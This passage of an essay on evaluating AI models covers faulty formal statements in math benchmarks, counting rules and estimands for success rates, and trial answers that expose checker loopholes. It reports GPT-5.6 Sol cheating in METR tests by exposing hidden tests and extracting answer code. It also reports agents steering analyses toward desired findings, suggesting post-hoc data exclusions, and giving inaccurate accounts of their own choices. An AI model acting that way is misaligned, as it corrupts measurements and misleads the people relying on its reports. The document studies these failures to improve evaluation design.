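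The programs can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested language models on 92 labeled problems, checking each problem for six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. At these rates, a model can help decide which statements a person should read first, but it can't be relied on to confirm that a statement is free of these errors.

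Defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults, corrected them by hand and ran two small proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the faulty statements, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. When they repaired ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original exercises, the success rates of the models they tested fell. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could have a plausible average score even though the results for many individual problems are wrong.

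These 20 problems accepted only proofs. If a task also accepts disproofs, as FrontierMath Erdős does, a formalization error that makes the statement false gives the model an easy disproof. The error then causes a false accept instead of a false reject, so it no longer lowers the score.

### How three benchmarks protect their statements

For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves a statement identical to the trusted copy, and it also compares every definition the statement depends on. This rules out proofs of similar-looking theorems, but it can't help if the trusted copy is itself wrong. To avoid such errors, the benchmark depends on Bloom's expert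 judgement and on the volunteers and staff who wrote the 50 earlier statements.

To lower the risk, *OEIS Open* takes its 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Adamczewski argues that such statements are less likely to contain errors than statements about complicated objects, whose meaning depends on a long chain of Mathlib definitions. This is reasonable, since there are fewer definitions to check, but whole-number arithmetic can still introduce cut-off subtraction and dropped remainders, which were common defects in the audit.

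A Gemini-based agent wrote the *OEIS Open* statements for an earlier project at Google DeepMind, and Adamczewski used them without further checks. He thinks some are probably misformalized. A human reviewed all 44 conjectures that the earlier project resolved and found no misformalization, which is reassuring because faulty statements tend to be easier and so should be over-represented among the solved ones. But that review can't have covered most of the 147 conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude's proofs with Comparator, five failed because their formal statements had what he calls "an unusual defect", and two that the first checker couldn't finish checking passed, which brought the total to 144.

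Adamczewski argues that the benchmark can still rank models because misformalized statements probably don't favour one model over another. The argument supports such rankings, but not the claim that a model has resolved 30% of the conjectures as their authors meant them.

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested their benchmark's statements for faults before giving them to any model. The benchmark has 200 research problems; mathematicians or AI systems solved 110 of them in 2026, and 90 were still open. Each yes-or-no question has a blank that the solver must fill with "true" or "false" before proving the result. Yao and colleagues filled in the blank once with each answer and ran Lean's automatic proof procedures on both versions. For questions that ask for a value, they filled in only the correct one. The procedures settled none of the 200 statements, so none has a fault that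 basic automation can find.

Two AI agents then reviewed each statement independently. One compared it clause by clause with the source, and the other looked for a trivial proof or refutation. Yao and colleagues repaired 22 statements. At the end, both reviewers passed 139 without comment, and at least one noted a minor problem in each of the other 61. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' results suggest some caution about reviews by models alone. Yao and colleagues provided stronger evidence for 50 of the solved problems by proving the formal statements in full from known solutions. These proofs rule out false statements, but a proved statement could still be weaker than the original problem.

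One rejected candidate shows how a statement can pass every automatic test and still be unsuitable. Vaught's conjecture, from mathematical logic, says that the number of countable models of a theory is either at most countable or as large as the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two, so if it holds, this form of the conjecture is true for a reason unrelated to models. Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, so an automatic search would not find this shortcut. A reviewer noticed it, and Yao and colleagues dropped the problem.

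Yao and colleagues also decided in advance that if a model submitted an accepted proof of a problem still listed as open, they would review the statement before claiming a result. They thought a mistake in the statement was more likely than new mathematics. Models submitted such proofs in three runs, all with access to the live web. They report that no model solved an open problem that had no published solution, which suggests that the list was out of date.

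### Checking a formal statement

An author can combine these methods into a routine that takes far less time than proving the theorem.

1. **Exhibit an object that meets the hypotheses.** It should be an ordinary example, and Lean should confirm that it qualifies. For the problem about periodic words with $n = 1$, where the period must exceed 2, the word aabaabaab... should qualify with $N = 3$. An author who tried to prove that no smaller number is a period would get stuck at 0 and find the mistake.

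2. **Try to prove the statement and its negation cheaply.** Lean's automatic procedures take seconds, and an inexpensive model can try for a few minutes. If either attempt succeeds on a supposedly hard problem, the author should read the proof to see which hypothesis or default it used.

3. **Evaluate small cases.** These should include 0, 1, the empty set and a case whose answer the author knows. A ProverBench problem says that the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ satisfy $x + u\sqrt3 = (2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u = y - 2x$. The solution $x = 0$, $y = 1$ gives $u = 1$, so the left side is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. The right side is 1 for $n = 0$ and already 3.73 for $n = 1$. The textbook formula has $x$ and $u$ the wrong way round.

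4. **Translate the statement back into plain language.** Someone who hasn't seen the original should do this, spelling out the type of every number and the value of every expression that could be undefined. The author then compares the two versions clause by clause. This step would not have caught the ProverBench mistake, since the source contained it too.

5. **Distrust a very short proof.** If a problem has resisted experts for decades and the proof takes a few lines, the statement is the first thing to check.

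The first step has a precedent in hardware verification. An engineer might check that a chip answers every request it receives. A useless design in which no request can arrive would pass. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting such vacuous passes automatically. The method can also produce an example in which the property holds non-vacuously, much like the ordinary object in step 1.

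A counterexample from step 2 or 3 needs interpretation. If a conjecture fails only at 0, the author probably forgot to exclude 0. A conjecture in *OEIS Open* that Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2013 fails at 550,172, and a missing boundary condition is unlikely to explain that.

Attempts to prove a statement also expose faults nobody was looking for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues summarise Boris Alexeev's December 2025 guest post for the Xena Project blog about formalizing solutions to roughly ten Erdős problems with ChatGPT and Aristotle. The faults this work exposed included a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition in problem 480 that required $m$, rather than $n$, to be nonzero.

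The length of a proof can suggest whether a formal statement is flawed but can't settle it, since some neglected Erdős problems have short correct solutions and the flawed version of problem 75 took real work to solve. In FrontierMath Erdős, the two problems GPT-6 Astra solved in the main test took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. That much work makes a trivial loophole unlikely, but Bloom still wrote an informal account of each argument, which is a better way to find out what the model had proved.

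## Units and inclusion criteria in empirical tasks

When a task requires a measurement, an agent can satisfy the wording by choosing what to count. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a coding model's success rate, and the log contains 100 runs on three tasks.

| Task | Runs | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Second | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Third | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The model succeeded in 33 of 100 runs, or 33%. The average of the three rates in the last column is 63%. If the agent drops 20 failed runs on the third task because they hit a time limit before the model could finish, that task's rate rises to 16 out of 60, or 27%. The overall rate then becomes 41%, and the average of the three rates becomes 66%. The agent could report any of these four numbers (33%, 63%, 41% or 66%) as "the success rate" without an arithmetic error.

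The per-run and per-task rates differ because they weight the tasks differently. If task $i$ has $s_i$ successes in $n_i$ runs, and there are $k$ tasks and $N$ runs in total, then

$$\text{per run} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{s_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{per task} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{n_i}.$$

The third task has 80% of the weight in the per-run rate and a third of the weight in the per-task rate. Anyone who can start more runs can therefore change the per-run rate. Another 100 runs on the first task, with the same 90% success, would raise the per-run rate from 33% to 61.5%, while the per-task rate would stay at 63%.

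Unequal run counts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model succeeds in 68 of 80 runs on the first task (85%), 7 of 10 on the second (70%) and 1 of 10 on the third (10%). It is worse than the first model on every task, but its overall success rate is higher, at 76 of 100 runs. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Averaging the per-task rates gives 63% for the first model and 55% for the second, which ranks them correctly.

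The per-run rate is still better for some purposes. If the log records real customers' requests, and 80% of them are for the third task, then customers get a working result 33% of the time. If someone chose the run counts for convenience, the 33% mostly reflects that choice.

The unit also determines how uncertain the result is. If the result is meant to measure how often the model succeeds on this mix of these three tasks, the 33% from 100 independent runs has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 5 percentage points. If the three tasks represent all the coding tasks the company might have, the sample has only three members, with rates of 90%, 80% and 20%, and the standard error of their average is about 22 points. Running the third task another thousand times would hardly reduce that error.

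### What to fix in advance

The substitution procedure for load-bearing terms also works for counting rules. It involves putting each defensible rule into the task and checking whether the number changes. Each row in the table below changes only one thing about the example.

| What to fix | Two defensible choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Share of runs that succeed, or share of tasks the model solved at least once | 33% or 100% |
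| Unit of analysis | Run, or task | 33% or 63% |
| Denominator | All runs, or only those that submitted an answer (say 60) | 33% or 55% |
| Population | All three tasks, or the first two because the third is "unrepresentative" | 33% or 85% |
| Time window | All runs, or the first ten on each task (say 2 of the third task's ten succeeded) | 33% or 63% |
| Duplicates | The first two tasks turn out to be the same problem reworded; count it twice, or once | 63% or 52.5% per task |
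| Missing values | The second task's two failures are really runs with no saved result; count them as failures, or drop them | 63% or 70% per task |
| Failed runs | Count the 20 timeouts, or drop them | 33% or 41% |
| Groups with no cases | A fourth task has no runs; leave it out, or give it a rate of 0 | 63% or 47.5% per task |

Dropping two runs from the second task changes the per-task rate more than dropping twenty from the third, because the second task has so few runs. An agent looking for a favourable exclusion would do best to search the smallest group.

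*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer list of choices that researchers can make after seeing results. The list includes the model version, how to average across runs, and which runs to exclude. It also includes the limits on tokens, turns and time, because a generous limit can give the model more room to reason in one condition than in another.

The fourth task's rate is 0/0, which Lean would evaluate as 0, while many statistical programs would skip the task without a warning. It is safer to require the agent to report that the rate does not exist. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) shows why this requirement needs to be explicit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were asked to reproduce published results, some of which were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code flagged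 all of the impossible cases and Codex flagged 90% of them. When the prompt encouraged the agents to confirm the published result, these figures fell to 70% and 60%. The drop was not visible in overall accuracy, which stayed about the same or rose.

### Cheating runs and METR's time horizon

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to count runs in which a model cheated (METR 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Some of its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

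| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The example's 20 timeouts produce the same order. The success rate per run is 33% if they count as failures, 41% if they are discarded and 53% if they count as successes. METR's results are much further apart, with the highest at least 24 times the lowest, partly because long tasks are scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain a confidence interval that extends to more than five years of full-time work.

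METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. The rule was already in place, so nobody can suspect METR of choosing that figure for convenience. Still, METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

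The definition of cheating is an inclusion criterion too. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. If METR doesn't notice the cheating, the run counts as a success under every rule in the table. METR also suspects that the exact wording of the task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the task's author may affect the result.

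### A spending limit in the wrong prices

Even a unit that seems to need no definition can cause trouble. FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) allowed each model $300 per conjecture. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark's program metered Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572.

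Astra solved three conjectures under the metered limit. Adamczewski and Bloom then recalculated the cost of every attempt at the actual prices and kept only solutions that cost at most $300. The disproof of problem 1 had cost $405, so the score fell from 3 of 68 to 2 of 68.

They could correct the score afterwards because the mistake had made the budget too large. An attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. If the budget had been too small, they would have had to rerun the failed attempts. The correction can't undo the effect on Astra's planning, however. When Astra had spent $300 at actual prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

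Further attempts suggest that this mattered little. Astra disproved problem 1 in one of three more attempts, at a cost of $1,384. It solved the other two conjectures in all ten attempts at them, never spending more than $271 on any one. Budgets and settings varied across these attempts, so they are a rough check.

Adamczewski and Bloom also report that Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt. They rightly keep this figure separate from the benchmark score, since it measures a different quantity, like the 100% of tasks that the coding model solved at least once. The result took over $220,000 of computing, and the count of attempts omits those that infrastructure failures cut short. The 68 conjectures cover only 65 numbered problems, so "2 of 68 problems" would be slightly wrong.

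The cost of the benchmark run depends on how it is defined. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000, about what 68 attempts would have cost if each had stopped at $300 in actual prices. But 65 attempts ran to the metered limit, and at $545 or more each, they cost at least $35,000. The lower figure is more useful for planning to repeat the benchmark, and the higher one for recording what was spent.

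### The estimand template

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for much longer. For example, they have to decide whether a new drug has succeeded if a patient stops taking it, switches to another and recovers. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) requires researchers to settle this before the trial. ICH is the international council through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on guidelines. The FDA's *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021) made the addendum guidance in the United States.

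An estimand is a precise description of what a study is meant to estimate. Researchers have to define it before choosing a method of estimation, so that convenient data or a familiar method doesn't determine the question. ICH defines an estimand by its treatment, population, variable and summary, and by a decision about how to handle events that disturb the measurement.

The treatment is everything that patients in each group receive, including the drug, its dose, any permitted background therapy and the alternative used for comparison. For an AI model, it is the model version, the prompt, the tools and the limits on time and money, so "GPT-6 Astra with $300" and "GPT-6 Astra with $550" are different treatments.

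The population is the set of patients the question is about, which may be everyone in the trial or a subgroup that had some characteristic at the start. In the example, the population could be the three tasks or a larger class of coding tasks that they came from.

The variable is what researchers record for each patient, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks. For the coding model, it could be whether a run passes the tests within two hours. ICH can say "for each patient" without discussing the unit of analysis because the unit is usually obvious in a trial. Someone evaluating an AI model has to specify the unit, since the variable could be recorded for each run or for each task.

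The summary reduces the individual values to one number per treatment, such as an average or the proportion of successes. The example's per-run and per-task rates start to differ at this step.

ICH uses the term intercurrent event for something that happens after treatment begins and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as switching drugs or dying. Timeouts, crashes and cheating are the equivalents for an AI model. ICH describes five strategies, each of which answers a different question. Applied to the 20 timeouts, they give:

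| Strategy | Question about the coding model | Per run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | How often does it succeed within the limit? | 33% | 63% |
| Treatment policy | How often does it succeed in the end, whether or not it passes the limit? | 33% to 53% | 63% to 72% |
| Hypothetical | How often would it succeed if there were no limit? | 38% | 66% |
| While on treatment | How much of the task does it complete before the limit? | Needs partial scores | Needs partial scores |
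| Principal stratum | How often does it succeed in cases where it would finish in time? | Unknown | Unknown |

The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a timeout counts as a failure. The treatment policy strategy ignores the event and uses the final result, so runs must be allowed to continue past the time limit. A run that is stopped at the limit has no final result, just as a patient who has died has no later blood pressure. ICH rules out the treatment policy strategy for such events.

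The hypothetical strategy's 38% assumes that the 20 runs that timed out would have succeeded as often as the other 60 on the same task. That is probably optimistic, since runs that time out may well be the difficult ones. Dropping them gives 41%, which is not an answer to any of the five questions, because dropping them also reduces the third task's share of the runs from 80% to 75%.

The principal stratum strategy is the easiest to get wrong. It concerns cases in which the model would finish in time, and the log doesn't show which cases those are. ICH warns against substituting the cases that did finish. If a slow model times out on every difficult run, while a fast one finishes them all but fails some, comparing only finished runs makes the slow model look better. ICH similarly says that an average over survivors alone would be the wrong summary of a treatment that saves lives.

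METR's usual rule is a composite strategy, and counting cheating as success is close to treatment policy. What GPT-5.6 Sol can do without cheating is a hypothetical question, which METR would ideally answer by closing the exploits and rerunning the tasks on which the model cheated. Discarding those runs is a poor substitute if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data, which are values that researchers meant to collect but didn't get. A timeout is an intercurrent event, so the specification has to define what it means. If a log file is lost in a disk failure, its values are missing data, and researchers need to choose a statistical method for handling them and state its assumptions.

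The template does not guarantee a good specification. *Measuring the impact of ICH E9(R1) on UK research protocols* (2025), from the research company ICON, reports that a study of British trial protocols found many incorrectly defined estimands.

### A specification with one answer

The following paragraph fixes every choice in the example:

> Report how often model M, with prompt P and the tools listed in the log, solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 within two hours. Use every run that started between 1 and 7 June 2026 (UTC), count each run number once, and start no new runs. A run succeeds if version 1.2 of the test program accepts the answer it submitted within two hours and the log shows no access to the test files. Every other run is a failure, including runs that timed out, crashed or left no result. For each task, divide successes by runs. Report the unweighted average of the three rates as a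 percentage, rounded to the nearest whole number. If a task has no runs, report "no rate" and name the task. Below the result, list the runs, successes, timeouts, crashes and missing results for each task.

If all 100 runs started in that week and none touched the test files, the answer is 63%. A reader who prefers another definition can use the counts below the result to calculate 33% or 41% without asking for the log.

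Some of the wording addresses a single case. "Started" determines whether to count a run that began on the last evening and ended the next morning. "Start no new runs" prevents the agent from repeating a task until the rate improves. "No access to the test files" replaces "no cheating" because two people reading the same log should agree on whether the model opened a file.

Counting crashes as failures is harsh, because a power cut that ended 40 runs would count against the model. The author could instead exclude runs that stopped before the model's first action. That rule is safe because an agent can apply it without knowing whether the run would have succeeded. A rule such as "exclude runs affected by technical problems" is risky because an agent could check only the failed runs for them.

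### How far people diverge

The specification above needs only division, but most empirical questions also require a statistical model, with further choices about which variables to adjust for and how to measure them. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data on football referees and asked whether the referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). In a later study, 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and their estimates also varied substantially.

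It is less clear whether the teams' views explain the spread. Bertran and colleagues write that in both studies the teams' prior beliefs about the hypothesis had no strong association with their results. But George Borjas and Nate Breznau reanalysed the immigration study and found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report more negative effects. Both findings could be right, because an attitude to immigration policy is different from a belief about the hypothesis.

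Fixing the estimand does not remove the variation. Bertran and colleagues ran AI agents nearly 5,000 times on the referee data and two other datasets, and told them exactly which quantity to estimate. For the referees, it was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The agents still disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in a dataset on television news they disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. They differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which regression method they used, and how they calculated standard errors and combined survey years.

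The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Agents found support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points less often, depending on the dataset, when the prompt described it as implausible than when the prompt encouraged them to search for a confirming analysis. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. A second model audited every run and rejected 57% of those with the strongest encouragement, against 23% of those with a neutral prompt, but results still differed among the runs that passed.

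### Agents with a result to find

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief alone can steer an agent. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the immigration data and a short paragraph telling it that it held either a favourable or an unfavourable view of immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The final gap was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views.

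Two agents, for example, saw similar negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with the unfavourable view took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed them to differences between countries and added adjustments, which is also reasonable. Miao and colleagues had a model review 160 reports on four questions, and it found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. A reader who sees only the final report is unlikely to notice the search behind it.

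Newer models may not behave this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and found similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned view.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" but did not specify the outcome, the follow-up date or any restriction of the sample. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the simulated datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

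Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much searching this takes. The data contained nine outcomes, each at two dates. If the 18 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%$$

of datasets. Opus's 54% is therefore roughly what it would get by testing every outcome once and reporting the best. To reach 98% takes about 76 independent tests, which suggests that Luna also tried different subgroups or adjustments. The outcomes were probably correlated, so these numbers are only a guide.

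The error lay in choosing the analysis after seeing the data, not in the analyses themselves. Luna's finished programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as they should, when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new data with no effect. It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong, because the prompt invited them to explore and asked them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. A false discovery satisfied the request as written, and whoever wrote the prompt could have prevented this by naming one outcome, one date and one sample.

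An agent's own account of its choices is weak evidence of how it made them. In another test on the immigration data, Luna compared six survey questions and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it had described the comparison as a check on breadth and denied that results were driving its decisions. Gunsilius and colleagues then ran Luna repeatedly on random subsets of the data, and it chose the same analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. The subsets contained whole countries because immigration is measured at the country level, and the data cover 154,921 people but only 46 countries. Treating each person as a separate observation of immigration would have greatly overstated the evidence.

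They use the same kind of repetition to correct an agent's result. In the simulated trials, this lowered Luna's rate of false discoveries from 98% to about 5%, but the corrected analysis was less sensitive than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected analysis detected an effect in 50% of datasets and the fixed test in 79%. Deciding on the test beforehand is therefore better if the author knows what to ask, even when a correction is available.

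Agents also suggest favourable exclusions in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to different users. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from days with unfavourable results. One request to the agent was for "valid reasons" to justify removing a date. The team now audits finished sessions for cases where someone excluded data after seeing the results, searched across metrics or time windows, or extended a test after looking at the outcome. The paper gives no figure for how often any of this occurs.

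The rule for turning estimates into a verdict also needs to be set in advance. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told Claude Code and Codex to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A specification could prevent this by stating, for example, that the hypothesis counts as supported only if the main estimate is negative and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

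Researchers usually guard against such choices by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. This works less well for studies of language models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can query a released model, so a researcher can try many prompts and settings, then preregister one that gives the desired result. Repeating the experiment with that configuration may even reproduce the result. The paper proposes committing to the analysis before the next model comes out and then running it on that model, which nobody could have tried in advance.

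## Testing a specification before an agent works on it

An author can find many faults in a specification by writing bad answers on purpose and running the check on them. Suppose a program must remove duplicates from a list of names, the test list is Ann, Bob, Ann, Cy, and the author is considering three checks. "No repeats" passes any answer in which no name appears twice. "Same names" also requires the answer to contain every name on the original list and no others. "Exact match" passes only the stored answer, "Ann, Bob, Cy".

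| Trial answer | Correct? | No repeats | Same names | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "Zoe", whatever the list | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ann, Bob, Ann, Cy | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ann, Bob, Cy | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cy, Bob, Ann | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |

"No repeats" gives two false accepts. "Exact match" gives a false reject, because the task never mentioned the order of the names.

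Trial answers like these take a minute to write. A fuller set, from cheapest to most expensive, looks like this:

| Trial answer | Expected result | What a different result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | The check looks for mistakes but not for work |
| The same answer to every input | Fail | The inputs don't separate right answers from wrong ones |
| One object repeated, or the smallest legal object | Fail, unless it really is an answer | A condition is missing |
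| A known correct answer | Pass | The check or the stored answer is wrong |
| A correct answer in an unusual form | Pass | The check enforces something the task never stated |
| The cheapest answer that a second person or model can find | Good enough to use, if it passes | The specification has a loophole |

### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found flaws in how seven of them judged the outcome. In τ-bench, one of the ten, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. τ-bench counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end.

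An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes every impossible task. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, scored 35% on the airline tasks. A few other tasks check whether the reply contains specific text from the database. An agent that copies out the whole database passes those as well as the impossible ones, for a total of 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

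Deleting the impossible tasks would lose information, because agents can fail them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 passed 20% of 50 airline tasks, or 10 tasks. If 38% of the 50 were impossible, that makes 19 impossible tasks, so o3 failed at least nine of them, presumably by changing records it should have left alone. A better repair would keep these tasks and also require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible, and why.

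*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) still uses τ-bench, and it describes success as a match between the agent's database and the expected one. By that rule alone, an agent that does nothing still passes whenever the task should leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark publish the score of a do-nothing agent, so that readers can see how much of a result requires no work. On BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, a do-nothing agent scores 0%.

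A language model that acts as the checker can also accept an empty answer. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the correct response to some tasks is "N/A", and the judging model accepted an empty reply. Another task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes, but the model accepted "45 minutes plus 8 minutes", which adds up to 53. When a model does the judging, it is therefore also useful to test it with a fluent answer that contains one wrong number.

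### Answers that ignore the input

The tasks in KernelBench are to write fast programs, called kernels, that run on graphics processors. The benchmark feeds random inputs to each kernel and to a reference program and compares the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that for some tasks these inputs do not affect the output.

One such task takes the mean of a softmax. Softmax turns a list of $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always $1/n$. A kernel that returns $1/n$ without reading the input is always correct. Another task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces any negative result with 0. If the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, every output is 0.

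Submitting a constant exposes both faults, but they need different repairs. The subtraction task needs some inputs above 2. No choice of inputs can fix the softmax task, because $1/n$ is always the correct answer, so the author has to ask for a different function.

KernelBench's inputs were also too uniform in that the numbers varied but the size of the arrays and their layout in memory never did. One kernel divides a list among parallel workers and reads past the end of the data if there are more workers than items. KernelBench passed this kernel because none of its tests used a list that short. Zhu and colleagues ran additional tests on a published collection of kernels and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

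An answer can also change with the input and still be worthless. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a ranking function, a quantity that should fall as a geometric procedure advances, showing that the procedure ends. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best-scoring ones. In the first few runs, some programs relied on information that merely tracked time, such as how many geometric objects of a certain kind the procedure had created so far. That number keeps growing, so its negative keeps falling even if the procedure never ends. Whoever writes a task like this can submit "minus the number of steps so far" as a trial answer, and if it passes, the score doesn't measure progress.

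### Copies and the smallest object

HorizonMath, the benchmark in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), has 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, and a program to check each answer. One problem is to find three Latin squares of order 10, each orthogonal to the other two. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two of these squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. Nobody knows whether such a trio exists.

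A useful trial answer is the same Latin square repeated three times. A checker that only tests whether each grid is a Latin square would accept it. HorizonMath's checker rejects it because it also tests every pair of squares for orthogonality. A square laid over itself gives only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of symbols, since each symbol is paired only with itself.

Trying the smallest possible object tests the wording. If the task asked for three such squares "of some order", three copies of the 1 × 1 square would be a correct answer, since there is only one pair to produce. Fixing the order at 10 rules this out.

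The author can't test the checker on a correct answer, because nobody has found three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10. But three of order 4 are known. If the checker takes the order as a parameter, the author can run the same code on them. If it rejects them, it would probably also reject a correct answer of order 10.

### Correct answers that fail

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. Each consists of a description of a fault and the code from before someone repaired it. A model has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to grade the repair. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and passed after it, while others passed both times and check that unrelated features still work.

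In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems (about 82) had tests that reject correct repairs.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems with faulty tests alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could pass those only by luck or by having seen the original repair, it could earn at most about 84% by skill. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining failures.

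Suppose a bug report reads: "The program crashes on an empty file. It should show an error message instead." The original programmer made the program display "File is empty", and the test checks for exactly those words. A model that displays "This file has no content" meets this request but fails the test. A test can also require a function name that the original programmer happened to choose. OpenAI describes a more general form of the problem, in which a task description allows several reasonable interpretations but the tests cover only one.

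Finding this fault takes a second correct solution, written by someone who has read only the task description, because the tests already fit the original repair. If the second solution fails, the author can either add the missing detail to the description or make the test accept any reasonable choice. Adding the detail is easier, but worth doing only if the detail matters to someone.

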